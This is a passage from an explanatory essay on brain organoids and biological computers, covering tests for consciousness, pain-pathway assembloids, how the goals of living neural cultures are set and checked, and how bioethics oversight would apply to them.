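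The researchers repeat the pulse many times. Software then builds a grid with a row for each location and a column for each moment, and enters a 1 wherever activity reliably rose above its usual level and a 0 everywhere else. It compresses the grid, much as a zip program compresses a file, and calculates

PCI = C log₂L / (L H)

where L is the number of entries in the grid, C is the number of distinct pieces that the compression finds, and H is the entropy of the entries, which depends on the share of 1s. Suppose the grid covers 60 locations at 100 moments, so that L is 6,000, and a tenth of the entries are 1s. H is then about 0.47, and a random grid would contain about 224 distinct pieces. If the compression finds only 56, the index is 0.25.

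A response scores low if it stays in one spot or if the whole brain does the same thing at once. A high score requires many regions to respond in different ways. Random firing adds little to the score because it does not recur after every pulse.

*Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity* (Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues, 2016) tested the index on 150 people who could say whether they had been conscious. Some were awake, some unconscious, and some conscious but disconnected from their surroundings, as in a dream. A single cut-off separated the conscious conditions from the unconscious ones without error. Because the cut-off was chosen to fit these data, its performance on other patients is stronger evidence. It identified 36 of 38 patients in a minimally conscious state, who show slight but definite signs of awareness. *Detecting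 the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients Using the Perturbational Complexity Index* (Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues, 2020) applied the same cut-off to another group and identified 92% of the minimally conscious patients.

Nine of the 43 vegetative patients in Casarotto's study also scored high, though they showed no sign of awareness. They may have been conscious without being able to show it, or the test may have been wrong. The patients couldn't answer questions that might have settled this, and neither could an organoid.

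### What happens to the index in a dish

The neuroscientist Marcello Massimini, who helped develop the index, and the ethicist Andrea Lavazza proposed adapting it for organoids. The measurement itself is feasible, since researchers already use a version on slices of animal brain, stimulating the tissue with an electrode instead of a magnetic coil and recording spikes instead of scalp signals.

In *Spontaneous and Perturbational Complexity in Cortical Cultures* (2021), Colombi, Nieus, Massimini and colleagues measured the index in flat cultures of rat neurons. It rose by 22% when they gave nine cultures carbachol, a drug that imitates one of the chemicals that keep a brain awake. Drugs of this kind raise the index by about 80% in brain slices, and in people it roughly doubles between deep sleep and waking.

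Half of that rise came from one culture, in which fewer electrodes responded after the drug. This lowered H and raised the index, although the pattern looked no more complex. Without that culture, the rise was 11% and no longer statistically significant. Colombi and colleagues suggest that a complex response requires the right wiring as well as the right chemicals, which supports the sceptics' view of flat cultures.

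In another culture of rat neurons, the index rose from 0.22 to 0.35 after a dose of carbachol. Colombi and colleagues warn against comparing such values with those from patients, because the methods and the scale are too different. *Evaluating the Effect of Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation on Disorders of Consciousness* gives ranges of 0.19 to 0.31 for vegetative patients and 0.32 to 0.49 for minimally conscious ones, so taking the values at face value would move the culture from the first group to the second.

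An organoid would therefore need a cut-off of its own. In *‘Consciousnessoids’*, Lavazza (2021) suggests testing human adults in various states first, then newborns, primates, rodents and finally organoids. Each step relies more on assumption, since only the adults can confirm the result. The last step also differs in kind, because every brain in Casarotto's benchmark group was capable of consciousness and the index showed only whether it was conscious at the time, while a test on an organoid would have to show whether it has that capacity at all.

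An organoid's small size is another difficulty. *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG* reports that in awake stroke patients, the cortex around the damaged area can respond to a magnetic pulse as if the patient were asleep. The response of one small patch of cortex therefore does not show whether a person is conscious, and an organoid is no bigger than such a patch.

### Brain waves like a premature baby's

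In 2019 Cleber Trujillo, Alysson Muotri and colleagues reported that human cortical organoids developed regular waves of electrical activity by the age of ten months. They trained software to estimate the age of premature babies, born at 24 to 38 weeks, from their brain waves. The software could also estimate the age of organoids from recordings of their activity.

Headlines about organoids with baby-like brain waves went further than this. The software had learned which features of a recording change with age, and organoids share some of those features. As Lavazza points out, this does not mean that organoids have the experiences a premature baby may have. Premature babies are also a weak benchmark, because they cannot report what they feel and researchers disagree about when feeling begins. The complexity index was at least checked against adults' reports of their own experience.

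Neural tissue can also easily produce waves that resemble a brain's. Colombi's flat cultures fired in slow, synchronised bursts like those of deep sleep. Carbachol broke up the bursts and made the cultures' spontaneous activity about 130% more complex, by a measure of how much information different parts of a network share. Judged by spontaneous activity alone, the cultures seemed to wake up, but their response to a pulse hardly changed. The two kinds of test can therefore give different results for the same dish.

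Later work has not made the 2019 result much easier to interpret. In-Hyun Park, a neuroscientist at Yale, told The Transmitter in 2026 that organoids are known for lacking robust electrical activity (*Five-year-old human brain organoids aged on schedule*). Their activity also depends heavily on the fluid they grow in, so a laboratory could get more or fewer baby-like waves by changing the fluid's composition.

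### Anaesthetics and painkillers

Lavazza quotes a proposal to test whether the bispectral index works on organoids. The index combines several features of a patient's brain waves into a number that helps anaesthetists judge how deeply unconscious the patient is.

If an anaesthetic reduced an organoid's activity, that alone would be little evidence that the organoid could feel. Anaesthetics act on molecules that neurons have whether or not they belong to a conscious brain, and ether even stops a Venus flytrap from closing. Painkillers raise the same problem. *Decoding Pain*, a review of laboratory models, describes pain-sensing neurons, grown from stem cells, that stopped firing when researchers added lidocaine or an opioid. Lidocaine blocks the channels that let a neuron fire, whether the neuron is in a dish or in a person's gum.

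A more specific test would be to look for the change that anaesthesia causes in people. At the right dose, neurons keep firing but the brain's response to a pulse becomes simpler. Anaesthesia may also change how single neurons work. According to one theory that Lavazza discusses, certain large cortical neurons normally combine signals arriving at their two ends, and anaesthesia disconnects the ends. If an organoid showed both changes at the doses that make people unconscious, and both reversed as the drug washed out, it would share a mechanism with the conscious brain. Flat cultures would probably fail, since their response to a pulse is already simple.

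### Choices that weigh harm against reward

Animal researchers often look for trade-offs when testing for feeling. Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel gave hermit crabs small electric shocks inside their shells, and the crabs left a type of shell they disliked more readily than one they preferred. A simple reflex would have made them leave both types equally readily. The crabs seemed to weigh the shock against the value of the shell, as one would expect if the shock felt bad.

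Lavazza's proposal for organoids is much simpler. Researchers would join heat-sensitive nerve endings to an assembloid that can move a muscle, and see whether heat makes the muscle respond in a particular way. Such a response could be a reflex that involves no feeling. People whose spinal cord has been severed may pull back a foot they cannot feel, because the spinal cord below the injury can trigger the movement without the brain.

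A biological computer could take a harder test. The software might offer a culture two routes in a game, with the longer route avoiding a burst of noise, and then vary the length of the detour and the strength of the noise. The result would still be hard to interpret, because a program can make the same choice by calculating

value = reward − w × noise

where w is a number that the programmer picks. A crab's trade-off is more persuasive because nobody designed the crab to make it, and because the crab has a body to protect. In a culture, people choose the pulses, decide which electrodes count as a decision and keep the settings that produce good scores. They could easily select for something that looks like a trade-off.

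Injured animals sometimes choose a place where they can get a painkiller, which researchers treat as strong evidence of pain. A culture of neurons might learn to release lidocaine onto itself even if it felt no pain, because networks of neurons tend to repeat whatever stops their stimulation, and lidocaine would stop the stimulation from having any effect.

### What four theories predict

Neural tissue gives no report of feeling and shows little behaviour, so interpreting a test depends on a theory of consciousness. Theories disagree about which features of a system matter for consciousness.

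| | Flat culture playing Pong | Unconnected organoid | Large assembloid with inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated information theory | Perhaps a trace of experience | Perhaps a trace | Possibly more, if its parts form a unified whole |
| Global workspace theory | No | No | Only if specialised regions share information widely |
| Higher-order theories | No | No | Only if one part represents what another is doing |
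| Views that tie feeling to a living body | Very unlikely | No | Only if it also regulates a body |

In integrated information theory, which inspired the complexity index, Φ stands for the information that a system generates as a unified whole. Learning to play Pong could change a system's Φ only by changing its wiring. A system can have Φ without receiving any input, and Wood and colleagues note that the theory seems to set a very low threshold for minimal consciousness. An assembloid would not automatically score higher than its parts, because weakly linked organoids might count as several small systems.

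Nobody can calculate Φ for any of the three. The calculation involves comparing the ways of dividing the system, and there are about 6 × 10¹⁷ ways to split just 60 elements into two groups. A culture has hundreds of thousands of neurons. A low score on the complexity index would not rule out feeling either, because the index only roughly tracks integrated information, the property Φ measures.

In global workspace theory, information must be broadcast to many specialised systems, such as those for memory, speech and planning, and a flat culture has none. Wood and colleagues argue that signals already spread widely in some organoids and that this will make scepticism harder to defend. But widely spread signals are not enough, because a generalised seizure spreads across the whole brain and the person loses consciousness. A good test would check whether one region of an assembloid can use information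 that arrived in another.

Higher-order theories require a conscious system to represent its own states. For example, seeing red is conscious only if the brain also registers, in some form, that it is seeing red. Neither the culture nor the organoid has any known circuit for this. A connection from one region of an assembloid to another would not be enough, because the second region would have to represent what the first was doing, not just react to it.

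If feeling depends on having a living body, a test would need to check whether the tissue helps keep itself alive, which a neuron culture playing Pong does not do. Consciousness in the temporo-spatial theory similarly requires a brain to combine input from its body and its surroundings, and *Human cerebral organoids and consciousness* concludes that current organoids cannot be conscious in that sense. Adding a camera to an assembloid would provide input from its surroundings but not from a body.

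The table therefore gives little reason to worry about the Pong culture unless integrated information theory is right. All four theories allow for consciousness in the assembloid under some condition, but nobody has shown that an existing assembloid meets any of these conditions.

### Islands of awareness

Tim Bayne, Anil Seth and Massimini coined the term "island of awareness" for a stream of consciousness that is not shaped by the outside world or the body and cannot be expressed through movement. Their three possible examples were a brain kept alive outside its body, a brain hemisphere surgically disconnected to stop seizures, and an organoid. Behavioural tests would miss any consciousness in these cases, but the complexity index might detect it because it does not rely on behaviour.

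Dreams and phantom limb pain, which people feel in a limb they have lost, make the idea easier to accept. Wood and colleagues cite both as experiences that do not come from current input, but the brains that produce them have already spent a long time in a body.

For the same reason, a disconnected hemisphere is a much better candidate for consciousness than an organoid. It has adult wiring and was part of a conscious brain for years. This is consistent with Bayne and Croxford's later argument against consciousness in disembodied organoids, because the hemisphere once had contact with the world and an organoid never did.

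A disconnected hemisphere could also help to calibrate the tests, because researchers can measure both it and the connected hemisphere in a patient who can talk to them. If mature human cortex gives only a sleep-like response after losing its inputs, a small, immature piece of cortex without inputs is even less likely to be an island of awareness.

### A pain pathway that ends too soon

In 2025 Sergiu Pașca's laboratory at Stanford published *Human assembloid model of the ascending neural sensory pathway*, which describes the four-part assembloid mentioned earlier. Its parts represent the skin's sensory neurons, the spinal cord, the thalamus and the cortex. The researchers lined up four organoids, which after about 100 days had fused into a strand nearly a centimetre long, with almost four million cells.

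Waves of activity began to travel from the sensory end to the cortical end. Goldman (2025) reports in *By re-creating neural pathway in dish, Stanford Medicine research may speed pain treatment* that capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies burn, immediately set off such waves. The team then altered Nav1.7, a channel that helps pain-sensing neurons fire. A rare variant that causes extreme pain in people made the waves more frequent. When an assembloid lacked a working channel, a defect that leaves people unable to feel pain, its sensory neurons still responded to a pain-inducing chemical, but the coordinated wave disappeared.

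The waves therefore vary with the pain that people with the same mutations report. Few proposed markers of feeling could match that correlation, yet Pașca says the assembloid feels nothing. In people, the signal matters because of what the rest of the brain does with it, and the assembloid lacks the rest of the brain.

Pașca's reason is that the assembloid lacks the regions that make pain unpleasant. The bioethicist Alta Charo likewise says in Michigan Public's *Brain organoids are helping researchers, but their use also creates unease* that there is no suffering without the pathway for emotional aversion. In The Scientist's *Neural assembloids recreate a key pain sensing circuit in a dish*, the pain researcher Kirsty Bannister says that the assembloid also lacks the pathway that carries signals from the brain down to the spinal cord. Evidence from patients supports the distinction between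 detecting damage and minding it, since people with certain brain injuries can say that a pinprick hurts but do not seem to mind.

This is a strong argument against pain in the present assembloid, but it applies only to pain that works as it does in people. It would also weaken if someone added the missing regions, which pain researchers have good reason to do because chronic pain is partly a disorder of how the brain handles the signal.

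### Organoids that lived for five years

In August 2026 Paola Arlotta's team at Harvard reported in *Nature* on cortical organoids it had kept alive for more than five years. Each was the size of a peppercorn and contained over a million cells. The organoids' gene activity and the chemical marks on their DNA changed on roughly the same schedule as in a child's brain. Those marks indicated an organoid's age on "clocks" based on samples of human cortex.

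The cells kept ageing on schedule through five years in an incubator. Many people had doubted that brain tissue could develop past the stage it reaches at birth without a body, so the result supports those who, like Wood and colleagues, expect organoids to keep maturing.

The neurons in the long-lived organoids began to decline after about a year. "Everything was great, but the neurons were suffering," Arlotta told The Transmitter, meaning that they were in poor health. The team then grew a second set in a fluid that supports electrical activity. At one year, these organoids had more neurons and stronger network activity than the first set. NIH's *Brain organoid maturation is driven by a lifelike developmental clock* (2026) reports that they kept firing for at least two years. The record age and the strong activity belong to different organoids. Muotri also cautions that gene activity does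 not always show which proteins a cell makes.

The team mixed precursor cells from nine-month-old organoids with cells from 15-day-old ones. The older cells skipped early steps and within two weeks produced types of neuron that normally take two months. They had retained their stage of development, as cells in many tissues do. Harvard announced that the organoids "retained memories of their own histories", which is easy to misread because retaining a stage of development is not a memory of anything that happened to the cells.

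These organoids model only the cortex, so they have no thalamus, brainstem or senses at any age, and Wood and colleagues' argument does not apply to them. An assembloid that combined several brain regions and stayed active for five years would be a fairer test of their view.

### What could change a reasonable person's mind

The value of any test depends on how often tissue would pass it with feeling and how often without. In terms of odds,

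odds after a pass = odds before × P(pass if it feels) / P(pass if it does not)

As an invented example, suppose someone puts the chance that an assembloid feels anything at one in a thousand. If a test passes 95% of feeling tissue and 5% of unfeeling tissue, a pass raises that chance to about 1.9%. If the test instead passes half of all unfeeling tissue, a pass raises it only to about 0.2%. Real pass rates can be estimated for patients, because some recover and describe what they experienced, but nobody knows how often a test would pass feeling or unfeeling neural tissue.

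Researchers could learn more about false positives by running the tests on things that almost everyone agrees feel nothing. Cerebellar organoids would make a good comparison, because they contain living human neurons but model a brain region that seems to contribute little to consciousness. So would the gel that learned Pong and a simulated network. If these passed a test as often as a cortical assembloid did, the test could not support a claim of feeling.

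A reasonable sceptic should take notice if one assembloid showed several results. Its response to a pulse would be complex, become simple under an anaesthetic while the neurons kept firing, and recover afterwards. The complexity would depend on two-way connections between thalamus and cortex, and disappear if researchers blocked them. The same version of the index would already have worked in mice and monkeys. Passing several of these tests would still be weaker evidence than it seems, because maturity alone could improve all the results. Researchers would therefore need to announce the criteria in advance.

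If assembloids with several regions stayed healthy and active for years but still responded to a pulse as a brain does in dreamless sleep, someone who expects feeling to emerge as organoids mature should become less confident. Supporters of integrated information theory could accept that result and still suspect a trace of experience. Evidence against their theory has to come mainly from studies of humans, who can report what they experienced.

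A positive result for consciousness would not show whether the experience was pleasant, unpleasant or neither. To investigate that, researchers would probably have to add the circuits for aversion that the Stanford assembloid lacks, then see whether blocking them changed what the tissue avoided. The experiment itself could cause suffering. Lavazza considers it ethically doubtful to experiment on human organoids that might be conscious and suggests using primate organoids instead, but admits that these might also feel pain.

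## Whether the goals of a biological computer can be set and checked

### Where the goal is

In today's biological computers, the goal is written in the software. Zhou and colleagues wrote a scoring rule for their grid task that gives the agent two points for reaching the food and subtracts 0.2 for hitting a wall. Otherwise, the score depends on how much stronger or weaker the smell has become. The culture receives regular bursts when the score is above zero and irregular pulses otherwise, but never the score itself.

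A programmer can change the goal by editing a few lines of code. Getting the tissue to pursue it is harder, because the tissue adapts to the pulses it receives, and these may not match what the programmer intended. Zhou's rule seems to have this mismatch. An agent that turns towards the food apparently stays on the same square, so the smell gets no stronger and the move scores zero. The culture would then get irregular pulses for a correct turn, which may be one reason the cultures mainly learned when to go forward.

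Whether the tissue has a goal of its own depends on what counts as a goal. In AZoLifeSciences' *Lab-Grown Brain Tissue Masters a Classic Computing Benchmark* (2026), Keith Hengen, the biologist who commented on the pole-balancing study, said its circuits have "no goals to pursue". That seems right if having a goal means representing an outcome and choosing actions to reach it. A looser definition would give the tissue a goal, but would also give one to a thermostat. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (Kagan, Earp and colleagues, 2026) proposes a ranking that could rule out agency but not establish it.

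### Avoiding noise without doing the task

Suppose a culture steers a simulated cart towards a lamp. Pulses at one electrode mean that the lamp is on the left, and pulses at another mean that it is on the right. The cart turns left if region A of the chip fires more and right if region B does. After a wrong turn, the culture receives four seconds of noise. Because of an oversight, the lamp is on the left in 80% of trials.

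A culture that always fires more in region A will turn left every time. Because left is correct in 80% of trials, noise will follow only 20% of its turns, compared with 50% if it turned at random. Its score could be mistaken for learning, even though the lamp has no influence on its steering.

To investigate, researchers could switch off the feedback, so that it stops training the culture, and swap the decoder so that region A now turns the cart right. They would score the two lamp positions separately:

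| Correct turns | Lamp left, before swap | Lamp right, before swap | Lamp left, after swap | Lamp right, after swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firing follows the lamp | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Region A always fires more | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| A software fault pulls the cart left | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Firing is random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Separate scores show a problem before the swap, but not whether the cause is a one-sided culture or a faulty program. The swap identifies the cause because it reverses the culture's errors and leaves the program's unchanged.

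If the researchers then turned the feedback back on, the culture could return to 80% without learning to follow the lamp, by always firing more in region B. To rule this out, the researchers would have to show the lamp equally often on both sides, so that always favoring one region would score only 50%.

A network can also become less responsive to stimulation without taking any useful action. In *Neural Autopoiesis* (2020), Masumori, Sinapayen and colleagues connected cultures of 47 to 110 rat cells to a simulated robot. When the robot neared a wall, a few chosen neurons received pulses. If more than five of ten output neurons fired soon after a pulse, the robot turned round and the pulses stopped. The cultures soon got faster at stopping the pulses.

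The researchers then made the pulses stop at random, regardless of what the neurons did. The stimulated neurons kept firing as before, but the rest of the network responded less. In a harder task with a real robot, three of five runs failed, and the response to stimulation also fell in all three.

Masumori and colleagues conclude that the connections from the stimulated neurons had weakened. The same thing happened in a simulated network when its plasticity rule weakened connections somewhat more than it strengthened them. The experiments were few, and fatigue could explain the result instead. Either way, the effect matters for control because researchers steer the tissue through stimulation. If a task is impossible or badly designed, the tissue may gradually stop responding to the signals meant to correct it.

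### Reading, copying, correcting and stopping

Tissue is harder to control than an artificial neural network in most respects, though it is easy to stop.

| | Artificial neural network | Living culture |
|---|---|---|
| Reading its internal state | Every connection strength is a stored number | Electrodes sample the firing, and most connection strengths stay unknown |
| Copying it | Exact copies | New cultures from the same cells, with different wiring |
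| Restoring an earlier version | Load a saved file | Not possible |
| Repeating a test | Can start from exactly the same state | The first test may have changed the tissue |
| Correcting it | Retrain it or edit chosen connections | Stimulate it or add chemicals, then see what changed |
| Stopping it | Halt it and resume later from the same point | Disconnect it at once, but the cells keep changing |

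Engineers with access to every number in an AI model can change one part, rerun the same test and undo the change, which nobody can do with a culture of living neurons. This access does not mean that anyone understands what the model will do.

Researchers can observe only part of what happens in a culture. In *Evaluating Encoding Strategies for Closed-Loop Classification in Biological Neural Networks*, Schottlender, Volkova and colleagues (2026) had 60 usable electrodes for a CL1 culture they estimated at 800,000 neurons, or about 13,000 neurons per electrode. Masumori's group could follow individual cells, but only because it had 11,011 electrodes for about a hundred cells. According to the review *From microelectrode arrays to all-optical and multimodal neural interfaces*, cameras can also record the activity of single cells while patterned light stimulates chosen neurons, with a delay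 of tens of milliseconds. Even a complete record of firing would not directly show how strongly each pair of neurons is connected.

Correcting a culture is difficult for a related reason. In software, a program can adjust each of a network's internal settings until the output is close to what is wanted. *Open and remotely accessible Neuroplatform for research in wetware computing* (Jordan, Kutter and colleagues, 2024), which describes FinalSpark's system, points out that nobody can adjust the settings of living tissue one by one.

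*Advances in large-scale electrophysiology with high-density microelectrode arrays* describes a closed-loop system that made the apparent connections between neurons stronger or weaker. The researchers inferred these connections from which neurons fired together.

Feedback may also make performance worse. Schottlender's team showed one culture pictures of the digits 0 and 1, coded as pulses, and trained software to tell its responses to them apart. They then stopped training the software and began giving the culture feedback. After a correct answer, the culture received 100 pulses a second for a tenth of a second, and after a wrong one, five pulses a second for four seconds. Accuracy rose from 91.9% to 95.6% with the best of five combinations of encoding and decoding. It fell with the other four, in one case from 85.9% to 62.1% (guessing would give about 50%). The feedback may have disrupted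 the responses, or the culture may have drifted away from what the software had learned to read. A session of the same length without feedback would help to tell which.

The same test may give different results when repeated, even when nobody is trying to train the tissue. *Stimulus-Evoked Network Dynamics in Human Cortical Organoids* (2026) reports that repeated stimulation weakens the response. Jordan and colleagues found that the current needed to make neurons fire rises over an organoid's life, possibly because support cells grow around the electrodes. Opening the incubator door also affects measurements so much that their system logs each opening.

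Tissue has the advantage of being easy to stop. Software can immediately cut the link between a culture and a robot, and the culture cannot copy itself to another machine or survive without its fluid and warmth. In a hybrid system, people would have to stop the software as well. People cannot truly pause tissue, because the cells keep firing and changing.

The short lives of organoids also limit control. FinalSpark's organoids at first survived only hours on the chip. By 2024 the best lasted 100 days, and the company had used more than a thousand organoids. *Our update on biocomputers* (2025) reports a record of seven months. A safety check on one organoid would therefore expire within months, and its replacement would need its own check.

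### What a "knowledge transplant" transfers

Mattia Gazzola's group at the University of Illinois has tried to work around drift and death. In *Computing with Living Neurons*, Kim, Dou and colleagues (2026) grew motor neurons from mouse stem cells and made them sensitive to blue light. They used the cultures as reservoirs, so the task-specific learning happened in a software readout.

They first recorded more than 500 cultures that they had prepared identically. The cultures still fell into four types:

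- 7% fired without coordination.
- 32% had slow bursts, about ten seconds apart, with single spikes in between.
- 44% had faster bursts, about a second apart, also with single spikes in between.
- 17% fired almost entirely in regular, synchronised bursts.

Growing a new culture from the same cells with the same recipe is thus a poor substitute for copying one.

The task was to recognise ten patterns of light, which contained one to ten flashes. After an hour of training, the cultures with the faster mixed bursts averaged about 80%, compared with 10% for guessing, and the best cultures of any type approached 95%. Accuracy peaked within one or two hours. By about four hours, the responses to different patterns had begun to overlap, and the fixed readout could no longer separate them.

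Kim and colleagues reduced this drift with what they call chaos control. They added a background light, a tenth as strong as the signal, that rose and fell once a second. The cultures' bursts synchronized with it, which made their timing more predictable. Accuracy then stayed above 60% for about six hours, up to three and a half times as long as before. After that the cultures gradually stopped responding to fast flashes, and the background light did not help.

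The "knowledge transplant" moves a trained readout from an "expert" culture to a "student" of the same type. The student first receives a small set of the light patterns. Software uses its responses to work out how its activity corresponds to the expert's, and the expert's readout then interprets the translated activity. In effect, the student's answer is

W(T(x))

where x is the student's activity, T translates it into the expert's terms and W is the expert's readout. Within about ten minutes, students with a transplant beat the best accuracy that they reached when the software started from scratch. After an hour, they were about 20% ahead.

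The transplant copied a set of numbers in software. No cells, connections or memories passed from one culture to the other, and the student's tissue did not need to learn anything. The readout can fairly be called "knowledge" because it contains the system's information about the task. But if the tissue itself had learned a skill, as the cultures in Pong appear to have done, the method would not preserve that skill after the culture died.

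Ease of control is a good argument for reservoirs, because the part that holds the task is software that can be saved, inspected and restored. Only the living neurons, which transform the signal, wear out.

### Telling tissue from software in a hybrid

The Doom player is harder to analyse because software learns at both the input and the output of the tissue. By default, one program learns to turn the game into pulses, according to the project's documentation on Mintlify. Another program, the decoder, learns to turn spikes into actions. Sean Cole, who built the system, warned that the decoder "tends to start becoming a policy head", as Buntz (2026) reported in *The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence*. A policy head is the part of a learning program that chooses actions, so the software could learn to play while making little use of the neurons' activity.

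To address this problem, Cole used a much simpler decoder for the video, which multiplies each spike count by a weight and adds up the results, with no constant term. He also built in tests that replace the culture's spikes with random ones or with none. In *doom-neuron*, he reports that all learning disappeared in these tests and concludes that "the CL1 is doing the learning".

The tests support a weaker conclusion. With this decoder, the score for an action a is

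score(a) = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

where each s is a spike count and each w is a weight for that action. If every s is zero, every action scores zero whatever the weights are, so the software cannot learn to prefer one. Random spikes contain no information about the game, so they are no help either. Both tests would therefore fail even if the living culture never learned anything. They show that information about the game passes through the neurons.

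The encoder could have learned which pulses make an unchanging culture produce useful spikes. Cole answers that living cells are not static, and that the same pulses produce different spikes at different points in training. This is true, but those changes may not help the culture play.

To separate the contributions, researchers could let the software and the tissue each learn or not learn, in all four combinations. These scores are invented:

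| | Tissue can change | Drugs block lasting change in the tissue |
|---|---|---|
| Software learns | 45 | 30 |
| Software stays fixed | 15 | 10 |

Learning in the software alone adds 20 points to the baseline of 10, and change in the tissue alone adds 5. Together they add 35, which is 10 more than their separate gains combined, so in this example each makes the other more useful. If both scores in the top row were 45, the neurons might still be passing on the signal, but their plasticity would contribute nothing.

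The drugs would have to leave ordinary firing mostly unchanged, which is difficult because some of the same receptors serve both purposes. Researchers could also replace the trained culture with an untrained one while keeping the software fixed. If the system played just as well, the skill would be in the software. A drop in performance would be harder to interpret, since the software might only have adapted to the first culture's quirks.

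When a hybrid of living neurons and software misbehaves, the remedy depends on where the fault is. Engineers can restore an earlier version of the software, but if the fault is in the tissue, they may have to start again with new cells.

### Dopamine as a reward

Electrical feedback has no built-in meaning for a culture, so some researchers hope that chemicals such as dopamine will work better.

Jordan and colleagues tested the idea on FinalSpark's platform. They added dopamine to the fluid in a "caged" form, bound to another molecule that keeps it inactive until ultraviolet light breaks the bond. Software stimulated an organoid through eight electrodes in turn and counted the spikes that followed. When the count rose, an 800-millisecond flash released dopamine. Over 240 rounds in five hours, the number of spikes generally increased.

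The researchers state that this single experiment cannot show that the reward caused the increase, and that they meant it mainly to demonstrate the equipment. Repeated stimulation alone might have raised the count, dopamine might make neurons more active whenever it arrives, or the light could have had its own effect. To test for reward learning, researchers would give some organoids the same amount of dopamine at random times, and others the flashes without caged dopamine. Only a larger increase with well-timed dopamine than in either of these groups would suggest that the tissue had learned from it as a reward.

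Human organoids can detect dopamine. *Reactive Oxygen Species Mediate Transcriptional Responses to Dopamine and Cocaine* describes the changes it causes in calcium and in a common signalling molecule inside the cells of organoids that model part of the forebrain. But a reward system also needs circuits that deliver dopamine to the right connections just after a useful action, whereas FinalSpark uses light to release it into the fluid around the tissue.

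Chemical rewards would not solve the problem of setting the right goal either. FinalSpark's software rewarded a higher spike count, and an organoid could earn that reward by becoming overactive.

### Whether brain-like minds would be safer

Some people hope that biology could solve the problem of controlling very capable AI. *Biological superintelligence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that superhuman minds built like human brains would avoid the problems of alignment and control "entirely". The post discusses brain emulations, brain implants, software modelled on the brain and genetically enhanced people, but not neurons in dishes.

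The idea seems to be that an AI's motives could be completely alien, while a mind organised like a human brain would want broadly human things. Supporters can make the weaker claim that such a mind, even if not especially good, would be less likely than an unfamiliar AI to want everyone dead.

Human history is an obvious reason for doubt, since dictators have human brains. A dictator with superhuman intelligence and no natural lifespan would be extremely dangerous. Making a brain much more intelligent also means altering it or adding something to it, which could change the traits that made the person seem safe. Nobody knows whether the person's values would survive. The plan also works only if these minds arrive before comparably capable AI. One commenter on the post thought that neither brain uploading nor good brain implants were likely to come first.

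The argument is even weaker for biological computers because it relies on the organisation of a human brain, which a flat culture of human neurons lacks. A person's concern for others depends on evolved circuits and years of living among people. A culture has neither, so human neurons on a chip are no more likely than mouse neurons to have human values.

A much larger assembloid might be organised more like a human brain. The features that could give it recognisable motives, and so make it safer, would also strengthen the case that it has interests. That would make it harder to justify owning the system, training it with unpleasant signals or switching it off.

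### Larger systems

The control problem today is that living neural tissue is unreliable. Current experiments do not show it working against its operators, hiding what it can do or pursuing an aim from one day to the next. Schottlender and colleagues say in their survey that the field still lacks well-defined interfaces, coding schemes and benchmarking methods, so it is hard even to compare the behaviour of different systems.

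Claims about larger systems are conjecture, and some researchers present them that way. In *Organoid Array Computing*, Leung, Loewith and Frisch imagine many organoids working in parallel, specialised organoids for different senses, and learned behaviour that passes from one generation to the next. They expect builders to rely on "guided evolution" more than on top-down design.

If that happened, checking goals would be harder. Builders who keep whichever organoids score best would know that these did well on the test, but not why. The one-sided culture that steers towards the lamp would pass too. Behaviour that passed between generations would also remove one of today's safeguards, which is that anything the tissue learns is lost when the tissue dies.

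The growth of eye-like cups in an organoid would be a poor basis for deciding what the tissue wants. Leung and colleagues also suggest that these cups indicate a "demand" for richer sensory input, but embryos form eyes because genes and chemical signals direct their growth, and the same process can occur in an organoid without any demand.

UC Santa Cruz (2025) announced a project to build a cloud-connected system in which AI helps to control the training and maintenance of organoids, using chemicals as well as electricity. In such a system, people would set a goal and the software would control how the tissue is treated. A badly chosen goal could lead to stimulation that nobody intended, at any hour. Fixed limits on electrical pulses and chemical doses that the software could not change would reduce that risk.

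### When control would be a harm

If the tissue had interests, several ordinary methods of control would need a moral justification. Feedback after errors might hurt it, scrambling a culture's connections to make it start afresh could destroy something it valued, and disposal would count as killing. FinalSpark replaces all the organoids on an array, usually at least four, at the same time. This is convenient, but it would be hard to defend if the organoids had interests and some were still healthy.

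Philosophers disagree about when death harms a being that does not know it will die. Some think death is bad because it takes away good experiences the being would otherwise have had. On that view, ending the life of a culture that had only bad experiences could be a mercy. Others think killing is a serious wrong mainly when the victim wants to go on living, and nothing suggests that a culture does. On either view, months of unpleasant training would be a more pressing worry than a painless death.

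The conflict is sharper than it is for software because a laboratory with doubts about a culture cannot save it, stop it and decide later, as an AI company can with a program. The laboratory has to keep the culture alive or let it die. It could disconnect the culture from the task and go on feeding it, which would stop any harmful behaviour without killing the cells. This would take up incubator space for a few months, and nobody knows whether a culture that could feel would be better off without stimulation.

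Control and welfare do not always conflict. A culture used as a reservoir, where only the readout of its activity is trained, is easier to control and needs no error signals, though its builders give up learning in the tissue. Monitoring that helps engineers predict a culture's behaviour could also show that the culture is in poor condition, and feedback loops can already suppress seizure-like firing.

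A badly designed task could harm the experiment, and also the tissue if it can feel anything. In Masumori's random condition, the neurons could do nothing to stop the pulses, which made the network less responsive. If the pulses felt unpleasant, this would also be about the worst possible way to train it. A laboratory can create the same condition by accident if it sets a task that the culture cannot solve. Software that stopped the session after a fixed number of trials without improvement would limit both kinds of harm.

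## Bioethics oversight compared with AI governance

A computer made from living neurons could fall under both bioethics oversight, which developed around research on people, animals and embryos, and AI rules, which developed around software. Neither was written for human neurons trained in a dish, so the easiest way to see what they cover is to apply both to one experiment.

### When a university trains human neurons

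Suppose a neuroscientist at an American university wants to teach human neurons to play Pong. She would order stem cells from a bank, turn them into neurons and put them on a chip. Three kinds of committee might review her plan.

An institutional review board protects people who take part in research, mainly by checking the risks to them and their consent. But when neurons come from a cell bank that has removed the donor's name, the board generally has no human subject to protect under American rules.

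An animal care and use committee oversees the care and use of living vertebrates, so it has nothing to review either. If the scientist took neurons from rat embryos instead, the experiment would get more scrutiny than one using human neurons, because the committee would check how the laboratory planned to house and kill the pregnant rat. But its review would end once the cells were in a dish, so it would not consider what the training might do to them.

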